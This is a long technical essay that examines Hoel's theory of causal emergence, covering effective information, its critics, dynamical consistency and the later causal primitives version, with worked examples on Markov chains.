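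Hoel could fairly reply that this is a different micro system, and that emergence is always relative to the system underneath. A commenter on Aaronson's post, who signed as Will, described a case where that reply is harder to accept. A cup of hot tea and a jug of cold milk are added to any system with causal emergence. The system pours milk into the tea, in amounts that depend on its macrostate, so that every macrostate ends up with the same number of microstates. The tea affects nothing else. But a uniform distribution over microstates now gives a uniform distribution over macrostates, so by the data processing inequality the macro level can't score higher than the micro level, and the emergence is gone. If it's absurd for the strength of a light switch to depend on a count of atoms, it's also odd for the macro level's causal advantage to depend on the tea.

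Will's other example is a wire that turns a device on or off. Four distinguishable low voltages turn it off, and four high ones turn it on. With all eight voltages separate, EI is 1 bit. Grouping the low voltages into two pairs leaves two "off" states and four "on" states, so setting the six equally often gives 0.918 bits. Pairing the high voltages as well brings EI back to 1 bit. Merging the two low pairs lowers it to 0.918, and merging the two high pairs returns it to 1. None of these distinctions makes any difference to the device, so EI is rising and falling with the number of labels on each side.

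He also considered voltages in between, where the device is unreliable. EI is highest if one lumps the unreliable voltages into one or a few states and divides the reliable ones as finely as possible, because nearly all interventions then fall where the device behaves predictably. An engineer with a faulty device would instead look closely at the voltages that cause trouble.

For a quantity that varies continuously, it isn't clear what "uniform" means. The power a heater draws, for example, grows with the square of the voltage. If an experimenter spreads the settings evenly over voltage, half of them will be below half the maximum voltage, but only a quarter will be if the settings are spread evenly over power. Both choices are uniform, but they'll generally give different values of EI.

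Another commenter, Greg Ver Steeg, suggested avoiding the mismatch by using the best possible input distribution for each description, then dividing the resulting capacity by the logarithm of the number of states. In the eight-state chain, both descriptions have a capacity of 1 bit. The detailed one has eight states, so it scores 1/3, and the coarse one has two, so it scores 1. The coarse description still scores higher, even though it no longer gets a better experiment, because it can carry as much information with two states as the detailed one can with eight. That makes it an excellent compression but leaves open whether it's a stronger cause.

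Hoel has moved some way toward his critics. In the 2021 primer he says that asking why anyone should accept EI as the right measure of causation would have been a stronger objection and a much better blog post. He grants that neither he nor anyone else has proved EI to be the unique or best measure. Aaronson had already asked in the comments, though, why he should prefer EI to "a thousand other numerical measures that one could write down".

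Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, agrees that a theory of causal emergence shouldn't depend on the assumptions behind EI. He still recommends uniform interventions at each level and repeats the argument about the atoms in a light switch, but he claims that his new measure shows gains even when the macro distribution is a coarse-graining of the micro one.

### Potential and actual emergence

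In *Causal Emergence*, Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee (2022) argue that even if one accepts Hoel's choice of interventions, the calculations in his 2017 theory establish only potential causal emergence. They point out that channel capacity is a normative notion. It is the rate a sender could reach by using the channel as well as possible, and an inexperienced sender may fall far short of it. Similarly, a system reaches its causal capacity only if something sets the right macrostates equally often. Whether anything does so is an empirical question that the transition matrix doesn't settle, so actual emergence needs separate evidence.

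Left alone, Hoel's noisy eight-state chain never leaves the part it started in. If it starts among the first seven states, it moves among them forever, and knowing the present state doesn't help an observer predict the next one. If it starts in state 8, it stays there. Either way, the mutual information between present and next state is 0 bits at both levels. The 1 bit appears only if something outside keeps resetting the chain or there are many copies of it with different starting points.

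Something similar happens in the network of noisy gates. Noise can always switch on a pair that is off, so all four gates eventually come on, and they then keep each other on. After that, the network carries no information from one step to the next at either level, although its best description still has an EI of 1.55 bits.

This doesn't make the 1.55 bits meaningless. A light switch controls its bulb even if nobody touches it. A causal claim is about what would happen under an intervention, so a measure of causal strength has to consider interventions that may never occur. That gives Hoel a good reason to ignore how often a system happens to visit each state, but not to replace those frequencies with equal ones.

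Hoel had anticipated part of this objection in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*. He wrote that nature may intervene on a system with some regularity, and that the resulting distribution may correspond to a macro description, so some systems might be naturally macroscale. That's plausible for a light switch, since people flip it according to whether they want light, without regard to its atoms. Aaronson answered that unknown causes could produce many other distributions too. Both are right, so the actual distribution has to be checked for each system. But even where nature sets the macrostates equally often, the data processing inequality applies to the resulting distribution, and the microstate remains at least as informative as the macrostate.

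One reviewer of Eberhardt and Lee's paper, whose report the journal published, agreed that the macro level scores higher only because the interventions at the two levels are "incompatible". The reviewer made a sensible distinction, seeing nothing wrong with that choice of interventions for studying a mechanism in itself but recommending other measures for studying what a system actually does.

Aaronson and Hoel are largely answering different questions. One is whether someone who knows the microstate could ever predict better by knowing only the macrostate. They could not, whichever measure is used. The other is how much an experimenter learns from varying the light switch rather than varying its atoms one configuration at a time. For that question, Hoel's method is reasonable and Aaronson's uniform distribution over microstates is a poor guide, because experiments on macro variables can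 be much more informative than experiments that try every microstate equally often.

The difference between those two experiments is only partly a property of the system. It depends on the transition matrix, since for some matrices intervening on every microstate equally often already uses the system's full capacity. But it also depends on how finely someone has divided the system into microstates, and on the decision to weight them equally. A positive result shows that, under that convention, the system has a coarse description with more effective information than the detailed one. It doesn't show that the macrostates have causal effects beyond those of the microstates.

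The difference matters for the neuroscience experiment Hoel proposes, which is to measure EI in larger and larger groups of neurons until it peaks. If researchers put each group into all of its states equally often, they would find the scale at which the brain responds most distinctively to their own interventions. To find out whether the brain uses that scale, they would also have to record how often the rest of the brain puts each group into each state.

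## Is the level with the highest score a sound causal model?

People use causal models to predict the effects of interventions. Eberhardt and Lee find no contradiction in Hoel's theory, but they argue that the model with the highest EI can be a poor guide to interventions. They attribute this to the theory's two equally weighted averages, one over the microstates within each macrostate and one over the macrostates.

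### Merging states with different effects

Eberhardt and Lee's first objection starts with total cholesterol, an example they take from the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Total cholesterol includes high-density lipids (HDL) and low-density lipids (LDL). Suppose HDL lowers the risk of heart disease and LDL raises it. Then adding ten points to someone's total cholesterol could increase or decrease the risk, depending on which lipids supply the ten points. Spirtes and Scheines call this an ambiguous manipulation.

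Hoel's averaging rule gives a definite answer by fixing the mixture, as if every intervention on total cholesterol were half HDL and half LDL, whatever the diet or drug. Eberhardt and Lee call this choice ad hoc and raise the same objection with the example of a thermostat. Under Hoel's rule, setting a room's temperature means averaging over every arrangement of gas particles with the right mean energy, including very uneven ones that behave nothing like an ordinary warm room. They find it more realistic that the setting produces one particular arrangement, perhaps the one closest to the room's current state.

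Eberhardt and Lee also imagine two microstates in the same group, one that leaves a caged animal alive and one that kills it. They write that, on Hoel's rule, the macro intervention leaves the animal half-dead. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the averaged row just gives each outcome a probability of ½, which is a sensible forecast for someone who doesn't know which microstate the intervention produced. But if the average represents an investigator's ignorance, investigators who know more should be free to use other weights, and Eberhardt and Lee point out that a whole set of macro models would then be admissible.

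Averaging isn't always a problem in causal modeling, since even a drug trial averages over patients who respond differently. One reviewer of Eberhardt and Lee's paper explained that the problem is averaging over different versions of the cause, because causal models assume that a cause has the same effect however someone brings it about. Another reviewer doubted the cholesterol example, arguing that if HDL and LDL have opposite effects, lumping them together should reduce causal power, so a search for the highest EI should keep them apart.

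Sometimes it will, so the question is how different two states can be and still be merged. Eberhardt and Lee knew of no formula for this, even for three states, so they looked for examples numerically. One way to measure the difference is to sum the absolute differences between the two states' rows in the transition matrix, which gives 0 for identical rows and 2 for rows with no successor in common. Eberhardt and Lee found a three-state system in which merging two states whose rows differ by 0.8 gives the highest EI. The following matrix isn't theirs, but it has the same difference and is easier to check by hand.

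| State now | 1 next | 2 next | 3 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column adds up to 1, so the next state has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The first two rows have an entropy of 0.881 bits each and the third has none, for an average of 0.588 bits. EI is the difference, 0.997 bits. If we group states 1 and 2, each of the two macrostates always leads to itself, so EI is 1 bit, which is 0.003 bits higher.

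A tiny change reverses this. If the first row is 0.71, 0.29 and 0, the three-state description has 1.002 bits and scores higher than the grouped one. When Eberhardt and Lee slightly changed one row of their own matrix, the search likewise stopped merging the two states, even though they were still much more like each other than like the third. They conclude that EI doesn't track any intuitive idea of which states are close.

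Their other example is Hoel's uneven version of the noisy chain, from *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, where grouping the first seven states also gives a higher EI. State 1 never leads to state 6 or 7, whereas state 4 leads to one of them with probability 3/7. The rows for states 1 and 4 in the transition matrix are 0.86 apart.

In both of these matrices, though, the merged states have the same effects in the coarse model, because none of them ever leads to the state outside the group. The intervention is ambiguous only if it matters which state inside the group comes next. Eberhardt and Lee accept that the right grouping of causes depends on how finely one describes the effects. Predicting exactly where a soccer ball will hit the goal may take a very precise description of the kick, but a coarse one is enough to predict whether it will go left or right. Eberhardt and Lee would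 therefore group causes and effects separately, whereas Hoel applies one grouping to both.

The objection is much stronger if merged states differ in effects that the coarse model does record, and maximizing EI can also merge such states. For example, a motor may be cool, hot or burnt out.

| State now | Cool next | Hot next | Burnt out next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hot | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
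| Burnt out | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Effective information (EI) is 0.731 bits for the model with the states cool, hot and burned out. Merging cool and hot into "working" raises it to 0.758 bits, the highest of any grouping. But a hot motor has a 0.2 probability of burning out at the next step and a cool one has none, while the two-state model gives both a probability of 0.1.

This error grows over time. The two-state model gives a working motor a 65% chance of burning out within ten steps. The real chance is 17% if it started cool and 34% if it started hot. After the first step, a motor that is still working is cool about nine times in ten, but the two-state model treats it as equally likely to be cool or hot at every step.

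### Grouping first or looking ahead first

The second objection is about time. Suppose that a researcher wants a coarse model of what a system does over two steps. She could find the grouping with the highest EI for one step and then run the grouped model twice. Or she could work out the detailed two-step probabilities first and then look for the best grouping. Eberhardt and Lee argue that the order shouldn't matter. Writing T for the transition matrix and A for the operation that finds the best grouping, they require

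A(T) × A(T) = A(T × T)

and report that most transition matrices violate this. In their three-state example, the search merges nothing at one step, but it merges states 1 and 2 if the researcher looks two steps ahead first.

The same thing happens in the numerical example above if we replace 0.7 and 0.3 with 0.8 and 0.2. Over one step, the three-state description has 1.104 bits, more than the 1 bit from grouping states 1 and 2, so the states stay separate. Over two steps, state 1 leads back to itself with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and to state 2 with probability 0.32. The three-state description then has only 0.982 bits, so grouping them scores higher. We therefore get a three-state model if we choose the grouping before moving to two steps, and a two-state model if we choose it afterward.

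I think this example is less troubling than it looks, since both models give correct predictions. Whether the system was in state 1 or state 2 matters less as time passes, so it makes sense that a coarser description suits longer steps. Hoel also treats the length of a step as part of the choice of level. But the example is hard to reconcile with the first version's claim that the level at which EI peaks is an intrinsic property of the system, because the peak depends on how often someone takes a measurement. Eberhardt and Lee add that such a macro model is "bespoke" for its start and end points, and that a researcher can't rely on extending it.

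Yuan and colleagues describe a simpler failure, in which the grouping stays the same throughout. For the motor, running the two-state model twice gives a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 that a working motor has burnt out after two steps. Calculating both steps from the microstates gives 0.02 for a motor that starts cool and 0.22 for one that starts hot, an average of 0.12. The results differ because the theory assumes at every step that the microstates in a group are equally likely, which is no longer true after the first step.

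### Dynamical consistency

A coarse-graining is dynamically consistent if its own transition matrix correctly predicts how the macrostates of the detailed system evolve. To check this, pick two groups, A and B. Every microstate in A must have the same total probability of leading to B:

Σ p(i,j) over all j in B is the same for every i in A

This has to hold for every pair of groups, including a group paired with itself. Mathematicians call a Markov chain with this property lumpable.

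For the faulty fan, grouping slow and fast as "running" is consistent, but grouping off and slow as "not fast" isn't, because a slow fan can be fast at the next step and a fan that is off can't. Over two steps, the averaged "not fast" model gives a chance of ¾ × ¼ + ¼ × ½ = 5/16 of going from "not fast" to "fast". The detailed model gives 0 from off and ½ from slow, an average of ¼. In the long run, the averaged model has the fan running fast a third of the time wherever it started. In reality, a fan that started off never runs fast, and any other runs fast half the time.

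Passing the one-step test is enough for every later step. Let M be a table with a row for each microstate and a column for each group, with a 1 where the microstate belongs to the group and a 0 elsewhere. Let T̂ be the grouped transition matrix. The condition above is then TM = MT̂, and it follows that

T²M = T(MT̂) = (TM)T̂ = MT̂²

and so on for any number of steps. For a consistent grouping, it also doesn't matter how the experimenter weights the microstates within a group, because they all give the same row. So the first of the two averages that Eberhardt and Lee object to no longer makes any difference.

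### What theories of causal abstraction require

Other researchers have asked when a coarse causal model is faithful to a detailed one, regardless of whether it scores higher. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) defines an exact transformation from a detailed model to a coarse one. The modeler lists the interventions of interest on the detailed model and pairs each with an intervention on the coarse model. For every pair, performing the detailed intervention and then summarizing the result must give the same probabilities as performing the coarse intervention.

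A coarse model is an exact transformation of a finer one only if every way of carrying out a coarse intervention has the same coarse effect. If two diets both count as "raise total cholesterol by ten points", for example, they must have the same effect on heart disease. The modeler could meet this requirement by allowing only diets that raise HDL and LDL in a fixed proportion, but that restriction would then be an explicit part of the claim. For a transition matrix, if the modeler allows interventions that set the system to any microstate and groups present and next states in the same way, the requirement reduces to dynamical consistency.

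Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern argue in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019) that exact transformations are too permissive because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide real differences between two models. They require the models to agree under all background conditions, and they derive the permitted coarse interventions from the grouping instead of letting the modeler choose the pairing. Their strictest notion, strong abstraction, covers every possible intervention on the coarse model. This line of work, known as causal abstraction, has since become a tool for studying neural networks.

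Causal feature learning goes further and builds the macro variables. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015) consider cases where researchers don't know the relevant features in advance and have to assemble them from very many micro-measurements. Two micro causes belong to the same macro cause if setting either one gives the same probabilities for every effect. Two micro effects belong to the same macro effect if they respond in the same way to every cause. The paper gives an algorithm that finds both groupings.

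In the original noisy chain, where the first seven rows are identical, this rule merges the same seven states as maximizing EI does. In the matrix with 0.7 and 0.3, it keeps all three states separate because no two rows match. It would also leave Hoel's uneven chain unchanged. Eberhardt and Lee connect the aim to proportionality, the philosophical requirement that a cause be no more specific than its effect needs. They acknowledge that strict unambiguity may be too demanding, and in practice causal feature learning merges states whose effects are very similar by some measure of distance.

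### Ties between groupings

More than one grouping can have the highest EI. Some of these ties are unavoidable and harmless. For example, if we raise 0.7 to about 0.703 in both rows of the matrix above and lower 0.3 to match, the two-state and three-state descriptions have the same EI. The two-state description is a coarser version of the three-state one, and the tie marks the point where the theory switches between them.

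Eberhardt and Lee suspect, but haven't proved, that worse ties are possible, in which two groupings of different sizes both have the highest EI even though neither is a coarsening of the other. For example, a five-state system might have one best description with three states and another with two, where the second can't be made by merging states of the first.

A small symmetric system supports their suspicion. It has six states: a left pair, a right pair, a middle state and an isolated state that always leads back to itself. From either state of a pair, the system moves at random within that pair. From the middle state, it moves to any of the four paired states with equal probability. EI is 1.317 bits for the six states. It reaches its maximum, 1.355 bits, when the states are grouped into the left pair plus the middle state, the right pair, and the isolated state. By symmetry, putting the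 middle state with the right pair instead also gives 1.355 bits. EI therefore can't be used to choose between two models that group the middle state differently.

These two groupings are the same size. Merging the middle state with only one of the left states, and leaving the rest separate, gives a five-state description with 1.351 bits, which is nearly a tie. The tie becomes exact if each paired state has a probability of about 0.55 of repeating itself rather than switching. The five-state description isn't a refinement of the grouping that puts the middle state on the right, so this is a tie of the kind Eberhardt and Lee postulated.

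Near-ties don't need the finely tuned probabilities that an exact tie like this does. Eberhardt and Lee argue that even a near-match between very different groupings would make causal emergence highly unstable. If researchers estimate a transition matrix from data, a difference of 0.004 bits may well be smaller than the error in the estimate.

### How much a consistency check repairs

Hoel has since adopted a consistency requirement. When he and Brennan Klein looked for causal emergence in networks, they tested whether the grouped network preserved the behavior of random walkers on the original, as Yuan and colleagues describe. In Causal Emergence 2.0, Hoel discards levels that aren't dynamically consistent.

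This check deals with the most serious cases. The motor's "working" state fails it, and the only groupings that pass are the three-state description and the useless one-state description, so the three-state model scores highest. In the six-state system, both placements of the middle state fail, because the middle state can lead to either side and the paired states can't. In any grouping that passes, the merged states don't differ in the effects that the coarse model records.

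Even with the check, the level with the highest score can depend on the measuring interval. In the example with 0.8 and 0.2, grouping states 1 and 2 is consistent over one step and over two, so it passes the check, but the best level still changes from three states to two. The check also doesn't remove the harmless ties or the uniform distribution over macrostates.

Consistency can't replace the score either, because a description with only one state is always consistent. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, therefore set two separate requirements for emergence, that a coarse-graining be admissible and that it improve some chosen property. They also note that more than one coarse-graining may be best for that property.

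Measured systems will rarely be exactly consistent, so researchers must decide how much inconsistency to tolerate. A tolerance based on a single step can be misleading. The two-state model of the motor is off by 0.1 after one step, whether the motor starts cool or hot, but after ten steps it overstates the chance of a burnt-out motor by more than 30 percentage points.

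## Is there one best level or several?

In 2025, Hoel gave up the search for a single best level. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel 2026), the journal version of the paper on Causal Emergence 2.0, gives two reasons. First, the original version of causal emergence depended on EI, whose uniform interventions critics such as Aaronson had attacked. Second, a search for the highest EI returns one level and ignores the rest, while many systems, such as brains, seem to work at several levels at once.

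Hoel also finds it counterintuitive that, in the first version, a winning macro level excluded the micro level even when the microstates it merged behaved differently from one another. In the new theory, a macro level adds to the causation below it without replacing it. Hoel compares any single level, including the microscale, to a flat slice through a solid object.

### Sufficiency and necessity

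The new score has two ingredients. Take a present state c as the cause and a next state e as the effect. Then

sufficiency = P(e | c)

necessity = 1 − P(e | not c)

where P(e | not c) is the probability of e when the experimenter sets the system to some state other than c. A light switch in the "up" position is sufficient for a lit bulb if the bulb always lights when the switch is up, and necessary if the bulb never lights when the switch is down.

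Hoel's example for necessity is a thermostat that reads 20°C. The room's temperature is necessary for that reading. The exact arrangement of air particles in the room would also be enough to predict it, but isn't necessary, because very many other arrangements would give the same reading. His example for sufficiency is a neuron. An incoming signal can be enough to make the next neuron fire, but not to determine exactly which ions cross the membrane, since that depends on noise.

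To score a whole level, Hoel sets the system to each of the level's states equally often, averages sufficiency and necessity over all the transitions that can occur, adds the two averages and subtracts 1. The result is the causal primitives score, or CP. Comolatti and Hoel (2025) point out in *Consilience in Causation* that for a single transition, sufficiency plus necessity minus 1 is how much the cause raises the probability of its effect, a measure that the philosopher Ellery Eells had proposed.

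CP also has an information-theoretic form, which Hoel uses for most of his examples. Determinism takes the place of sufficiency, and one minus degeneracy, which he calls specificity, takes the place of necessity:

CP = determinism + (1 − degeneracy) − 1

The ones cancel, so this is the effectiveness of the first version, which is EI divided by log₂ n. Hoel dropped the factor log₂ n because it makes scores at levels of different sizes hard to compare. In 2017 he had defended that factor by comparing a dial with a switch, but the two now tie, with a CP of 1 each.

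### A path from micro to macro

A path is a series of coarse-grainings, each of which merges some groups of the one before. With four states, one could merge states 1 and 2, then add state 3 to the group, then add state 4. Hoel uses only dynamically consistent coarse-grainings, and at each step he records the gain:

ΔCP = CP at this step − CP at the previous step

The total gain along the path is the system's degree of causal emergence.

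The path ends at the level with the highest CP. If several levels tie, Hoel chooses the one with the most states. For example, the six AND gates in three pairs have a CP of 1 when described as three pairs, and also when described only as "all on" or "not all on". The first description has eight states and the second has two, so Hoel chooses the first. He then takes the longest consistent path from the microscale to that endpoint.

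In his main example, CP rises from 0.66 to 1. The system has eight states, four of which have identical rows in the transition matrix. His figures fit a matrix in which those four move at random among themselves and the other four each have one certain successor, all different. The eight-state description has an EI of 2 bits out of a possible 3, so its CP is 2/3. Merging two of the four random states raises CP to 0.76, adding the third raises it to 0.87, and adding the last raises it to 1. Further merging does not raise CP, so the causal emergence is 0.33.

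### Emergent complexity

Hoel wanted to know whether a system's gains come mostly from one level or from many. He divides each gain by the total, so that the shares pᵢ add up to 1, and takes their entropy:

EC = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Emergent complexity is 0 if a single step accounts for the whole gain, and log₂ L if L steps contribute equally.

Hoel illustrates this with two systems of eight states, each divided into two halves of four. In the first, the four states of each half are interchangeable. CP rises from 0.14 to 0.41, and the last merge contributes 0.18 of that gain, so Hoel calls the system "top-heavy". In the second, one state in each half behaves differently from the other three, and the largest gain comes earlier on the path. The emergent complexity of the top-heavy system is 1.67 bits. For the second system, Hoel gave 2.07 bits in the 2025 preprint and 2.56 in the journal version.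 The maximum for a path of six merges is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

A simple reconstruction of the top-heavy system matches all of Hoel's figures for it. In this reconstruction, each state stays in its own half with probability 6/7 and is equally likely to land on any of the four states in the half it goes to, and the merges alternate between the two halves.

| Number of states | EI (bits) | CP |
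|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.408 | 0.136 |
| 7 | 0.401 | 0.143 |
| 6 | 0.408 | 0.158 |
| 5 | 0.394 | 0.169 |
| 4 | 0.408 | 0.204 |
| 3 | 0.367 | 0.232 |
| 2 | 0.408 | 0.408 |

Effective information (EI) never rises above its starting value. CP triples because log₂ n falls from 3 to 1. The intermediate steps count as contributing levels, although they correspond to nothing in the system. The four states in each half are interchangeable, so there is no reason to group two of them and leave the other two separate.

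A shortcut in the preprint's supplement, which Hoel adapted from work by Jiang Zhang and colleagues, gives a more natural answer. It uses the singular values of the transition matrix, which indicate how strongly the system preserves different distinctions among its states. For the top-heavy system, the shortcut gives one positive contribution, of 0.61, whereas the path has six. For the other system, it gives three, of 0.489, 0.06 and 0.06.

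The order of merging matters too. If we merge all of one half before starting on the other, CP drops to 0.117 at five states, below its starting value, and then climbs to the same 0.408. This path also has six consistent steps, so Hoel's preference for the longest path doesn't decide between the two. If we ignore the steps where CP falls, emergent complexity is 1.46 bits on this path instead of 1.67. Hoel lists the reliance on one chosen path as a limitation of the theory.

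### Comparing each level with every level below it

Jansma and Hoel removed that limitation in October 2025. For each coarse-graining of a system, their method finds all the finer ones whose states could be merged to produce it. It then subtracts the highest CP among these from the coarse-graining's own CP. If the difference is positive, the coarse-graining belongs to what they call the emergent hierarchy. The microscale has nothing below it, so it keeps its whole CP.

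One example system with six states has a CP of 0.63 at the micro level. A poorly chosen grouping of the states lowers CP to 0.13, because transitions become much less predictable. Grouping them into the right pairs raises it to 0.84. Multiplying CP by log₂ n, where n is the number of states at that level, gives EI in bits. EI is about 1.63 bits for the six-state description, 0.21 for the poor grouping and 1.33 for the good one. Under the first version of the theory, the good grouping would therefore be a case of causal reduction, because its EI is lower than that of the six-state description.

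Another example has five states: a source, two states that form a cycle, and two sinks. Only five of the 52 possible groupings contribute. The largest contribution comes from grouping the states into source, cycle and sinks, which is how a person would probably describe the system. This is the method's most attractive result, because the algorithm finds that grouping without being given the states' roles.

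The contributions don't generally add up to the maximum CP of 1, so they aren't shares of a fixed total, even though Jansma and Hoel call their method "causal apportioning". They hope other mathematical tools, such as Shapley values from game theory, will provide a division that does add up.

The extended version of emergent complexity has two parts. The first is the entropy of the gains, now averaged over all paths through the hierarchy. The second measures how unequal the contributions are among groupings with the same number of states. A system is complex if its gains are spread over groupings of many sizes, but some groupings of each size contribute much more than others.

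To see how this varies, they grew networks of 40 nodes, treating each node as a state and each link as a possible transition. They varied how strongly new nodes preferred to link to nodes that already had many links. The contributions were concentrated near the microscale when this preference was weak, and moved toward the coarsest levels as it strengthened and a few hubs came to dominate. Complexity peaked near the setting that produces scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many links. The result is suggestive, but it rests on five networks per setting and on sampled hierarchies.

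### Sampling, and what it can miss

The algorithm has to sample groupings, because 40 states can be grouped in more than 10³⁵ ways. It starts at the microscale, tries every way of merging two groups, keeps the best merge and repeats until one group is left. A single run tests 10,660 groupings. The algorithm also explores routes that start from several of the best first merges.

Such a search can miss a good level if the merges leading to it look unpromising at first. It can also overstate a level's contribution, because it compares each level only with the finer levels it happened to sample and may have skipped a finer level that scores higher.

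Two other limits matter more for interpreting the results. Jansma and Hoel assume that they know the true transition matrix, and they haven't yet applied the method to measured data. They also dropped the requirement of dynamical consistency and reported, without showing the data, that this made no significant difference to their results.

The consistency check matters for the motor that can be cool, hot or burnt out. CP is 0.46 for the three-state description and 0.76 for the two-state one, which merges cool and hot into "working". Without the check, the merged description therefore makes a large contribution, although it badly overstates how soon a cool motor will burn out. The same merge raised EI by only 0.027 bits. Jansma and Hoel hold that earlier mathematical criticisms, such as Eberhardt and Lee's, no longer apply to the new theory, but for ambiguous merging this is true only if the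 theory keeps the check.

### Building a system with one emergent level

Jansma and Hoel also use cycles of states to design systems in which only one macro level contributes. At each step, the system stays in its current state with probability 0.2 and moves to the next state in the cycle with probability 0.8. Merging part of a cycle usually makes the description worse, but merging the whole cycle produces a single state that always leads to itself. They suggest that controlling which level contributes might one day help to keep brain implants working at the scale of human psychology.

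One of their examples has two cycles of four states. With these probabilities, CP is 0.76 for the eight states and 1 for the two-state description, which records only which cycle the system is in. But EI falls from 2.28 bits to 1 bit. The present state determines which cycle the system will be in next, but it also influences the position within that cycle, which someone who knows the exact state can predict correctly four times in five. The single emergent level omits this influence.

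The recipe needs some care, because a cycle with an even number of states has an intermediate level, in which the system mostly alternates between odd and even positions. In a system with one four-state cycle and three states that never change, grouping the cycle into odd and even positions raises CP from 0.853 at the micro level to 0.876, and merging the whole cycle raises it to 1, so two macro levels contribute instead of one.

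### Does the score depend on the interventions?

Jansma and Hoel repeat Hoel's claim that causal emergence no longer depends on uniform interventions. Hoel's evidence is a system with two blocks of four states that moves at random among the states of its current block. He sets the states of both levels according to the system's long-run frequencies, so the macro distribution is a coarse-grained version of the micro one, and CP is still higher at the macro level.

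A short derivation, which neither paper gives in this general form, explains why. The algebra that split EI into determinism and degeneracy works for any intervention distribution, not only the uniform one, and it gives

CP = [H(next) − H(next | now)] / log₂ n = I(now; next) / log₂ n

So in this form CP is mutual information divided by the largest value it could have for that number of states. If the two levels share an intervention distribution, the data processing inequality still holds, and the mutual information can't rise from n microstates to m macrostates. The macro level scores higher exactly when

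I(macro) / I(micro) > log₂ m / log₂ n

To score higher, a grouping must keep a larger share of the information than of the maximum possible information. A grouping that loses no information always scores higher, as long as there was some information to begin with and at least two states remain, because only the maximum, which is the divisor, gets smaller.

In the two-block system both levels have 1 bit. The maximum is 3 bits for the eight-state description and 1 bit for the two-state description, so CP rises from 1/3 to 1 only because the same bit is divided by a smaller number. In the first version, the gain came from changing the experiment between levels, but here the experiment is the same. Greg Ver Steeg had suggested a similar division in the comments on Aaronson's post.

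Hoel considers it a flaw that EI shows no emergence in this system. He then gradually raises the probability that each state repeats itself, until all eight states are perfectly stable. Halfway through, the eight-state description has an EI of 1.45 bits and a CP of 0.48. When each state repeats itself 99% of the time, it has an EI of 2.90 bits and a CP of 0.97. The two-state description has an EI of 1 bit and a CP of 1 throughout. So even at 99%, the two-state description counts as slightly causally emergent under the theory, although it discards about two thirds of the information. Hoel finds it sensible that the gain shrinks smoothly to zero, and this is sensible if the aim is to measure how reliable a description is for its size.

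The score also depends on how finely someone divides the microscale. If each block had 512 interchangeable states instead of four, the microscale would still have 1 bit of effective information, but its maximum would be 10 bits and its CP 0.1. Causal emergence would rise from 0.67 to 0.9 even though the blocks would behave the same way.

So in some systems a gain appears without a separate uniform distribution at each level. But the interventions can still matter, as a system of three states shows.

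| State now | 1 next | 2 next | 3 next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the experimenter sets the three states equally often, CP is 0.94. Grouping states 1 and 2 and setting the two macrostates equally often gives a CP of 1, which is causal emergence. If the experimenter instead keeps the original frequencies, setting the group two thirds of the time and state 3 one third of the time, CP is 0.92, which is causal reduction. The grouping is dynamically consistent, so only the intervention distribution differs.

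The observed distribution can also remove the effect entirely, as it did for the noisy chain. The two-block system never leaves the block it starts in, so both scores are 0. Comolatti and Hoel accept this consequence of using observed frequencies, and note that a system settled into a fixed point would then have no causation at all. They also see problems with uniform interventions, which count every possible intervention equally. If a friend forgets to water a plant and it dies, the Queen of England is then just as much to blame, since she could have watered it too. For their main results they prefer a third option, which considers only interventions close to the system's actual state, though they concede that this leaves open how close the interventions must be.

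### The other form of the score

The form of CP that uses sufficiency and necessity isn't a mutual information, so the derivation doesn't cover it and it needs a separate check.

In the two-block system, each microstate leads to each of four successors with probability 1/4, so sufficiency is 1/4. Suppose the experimenter sets one of the other seven states instead. Three of them are in the same block and lead to a given successor with probability 1/4, while the other four never lead to it. The average is 3/28, so necessity is 25/28. Then

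CP = 1/4 + 25/28 − 1 = 1/7

For the two-state description, both quantities are 1, and so is CP. The gain is larger than in the information-theoretic form and depends even more on how finely one divides the system. For two equal blocks with n states in all, CP is 1/(n − 1), or 1/1,023 for blocks of 512 states each.

This form does better on the three-state system. CP is 0.96 for the three states and 1 for the two macrostates, whether or not the experimenter sets the macrostates equally often. Each macrostate has exactly one successor and no two share one, so sufficiency and necessity are both 1 whatever the weights. The claim of independence from the interventions is therefore stronger here. However, the two forms of the score can give different results on whether a system has any causal emergence. With the original frequencies, moving from the three states to the macrostates raises the score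 in this form and lowers it in the other.

Much of the gain in this form comes from scoring the two levels on different effects, a microstate on the exact next microstate and a macrostate only on the next block. If the microstate is also scored on the next block, its sufficiency rises from 1/4 to 1. Its necessity falls to 4/7, because three of the seven alternatives would keep the system in the same block. CP therefore rises from 1/7 to 4/7. The macro level's remaining advantage is Hoel's point about the thermostat, that the block is necessary for the outcome and no single microstate in it is.

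A reader of Hoel's newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, raised a related doubt in the comments, asking how a gain in CP could be irreducible if anyone can compute the macro level from the micro level. The reply called this "non-mysterious irreducibility" and compared it to an XOR gate, which switches on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. One input alone gives no information about the output, yet how the gate works is no mystery. The reader objected that one can build an XOR gate from simpler gates. A more serious difficulty is that one input only partly determines the gate's output, whereas a microstate includes everything that the macrostate does, so knowing the microstate is like knowing both inputs.

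## Do other measures of emergence pick out the same levels?

Hoel's scores measure how reliably and distinctively a system's states lead to their successors. Other researchers look for information that a whole system carries and its parts don't, for levels that an observer can predict without looking below them, or for dynamics that are nearly reversible. These approaches often pick out the same level as Hoel's scores on small noisy systems, but on other systems they give different answers, sometimes even about whether there is any emergence.

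### Other measures of causal strength

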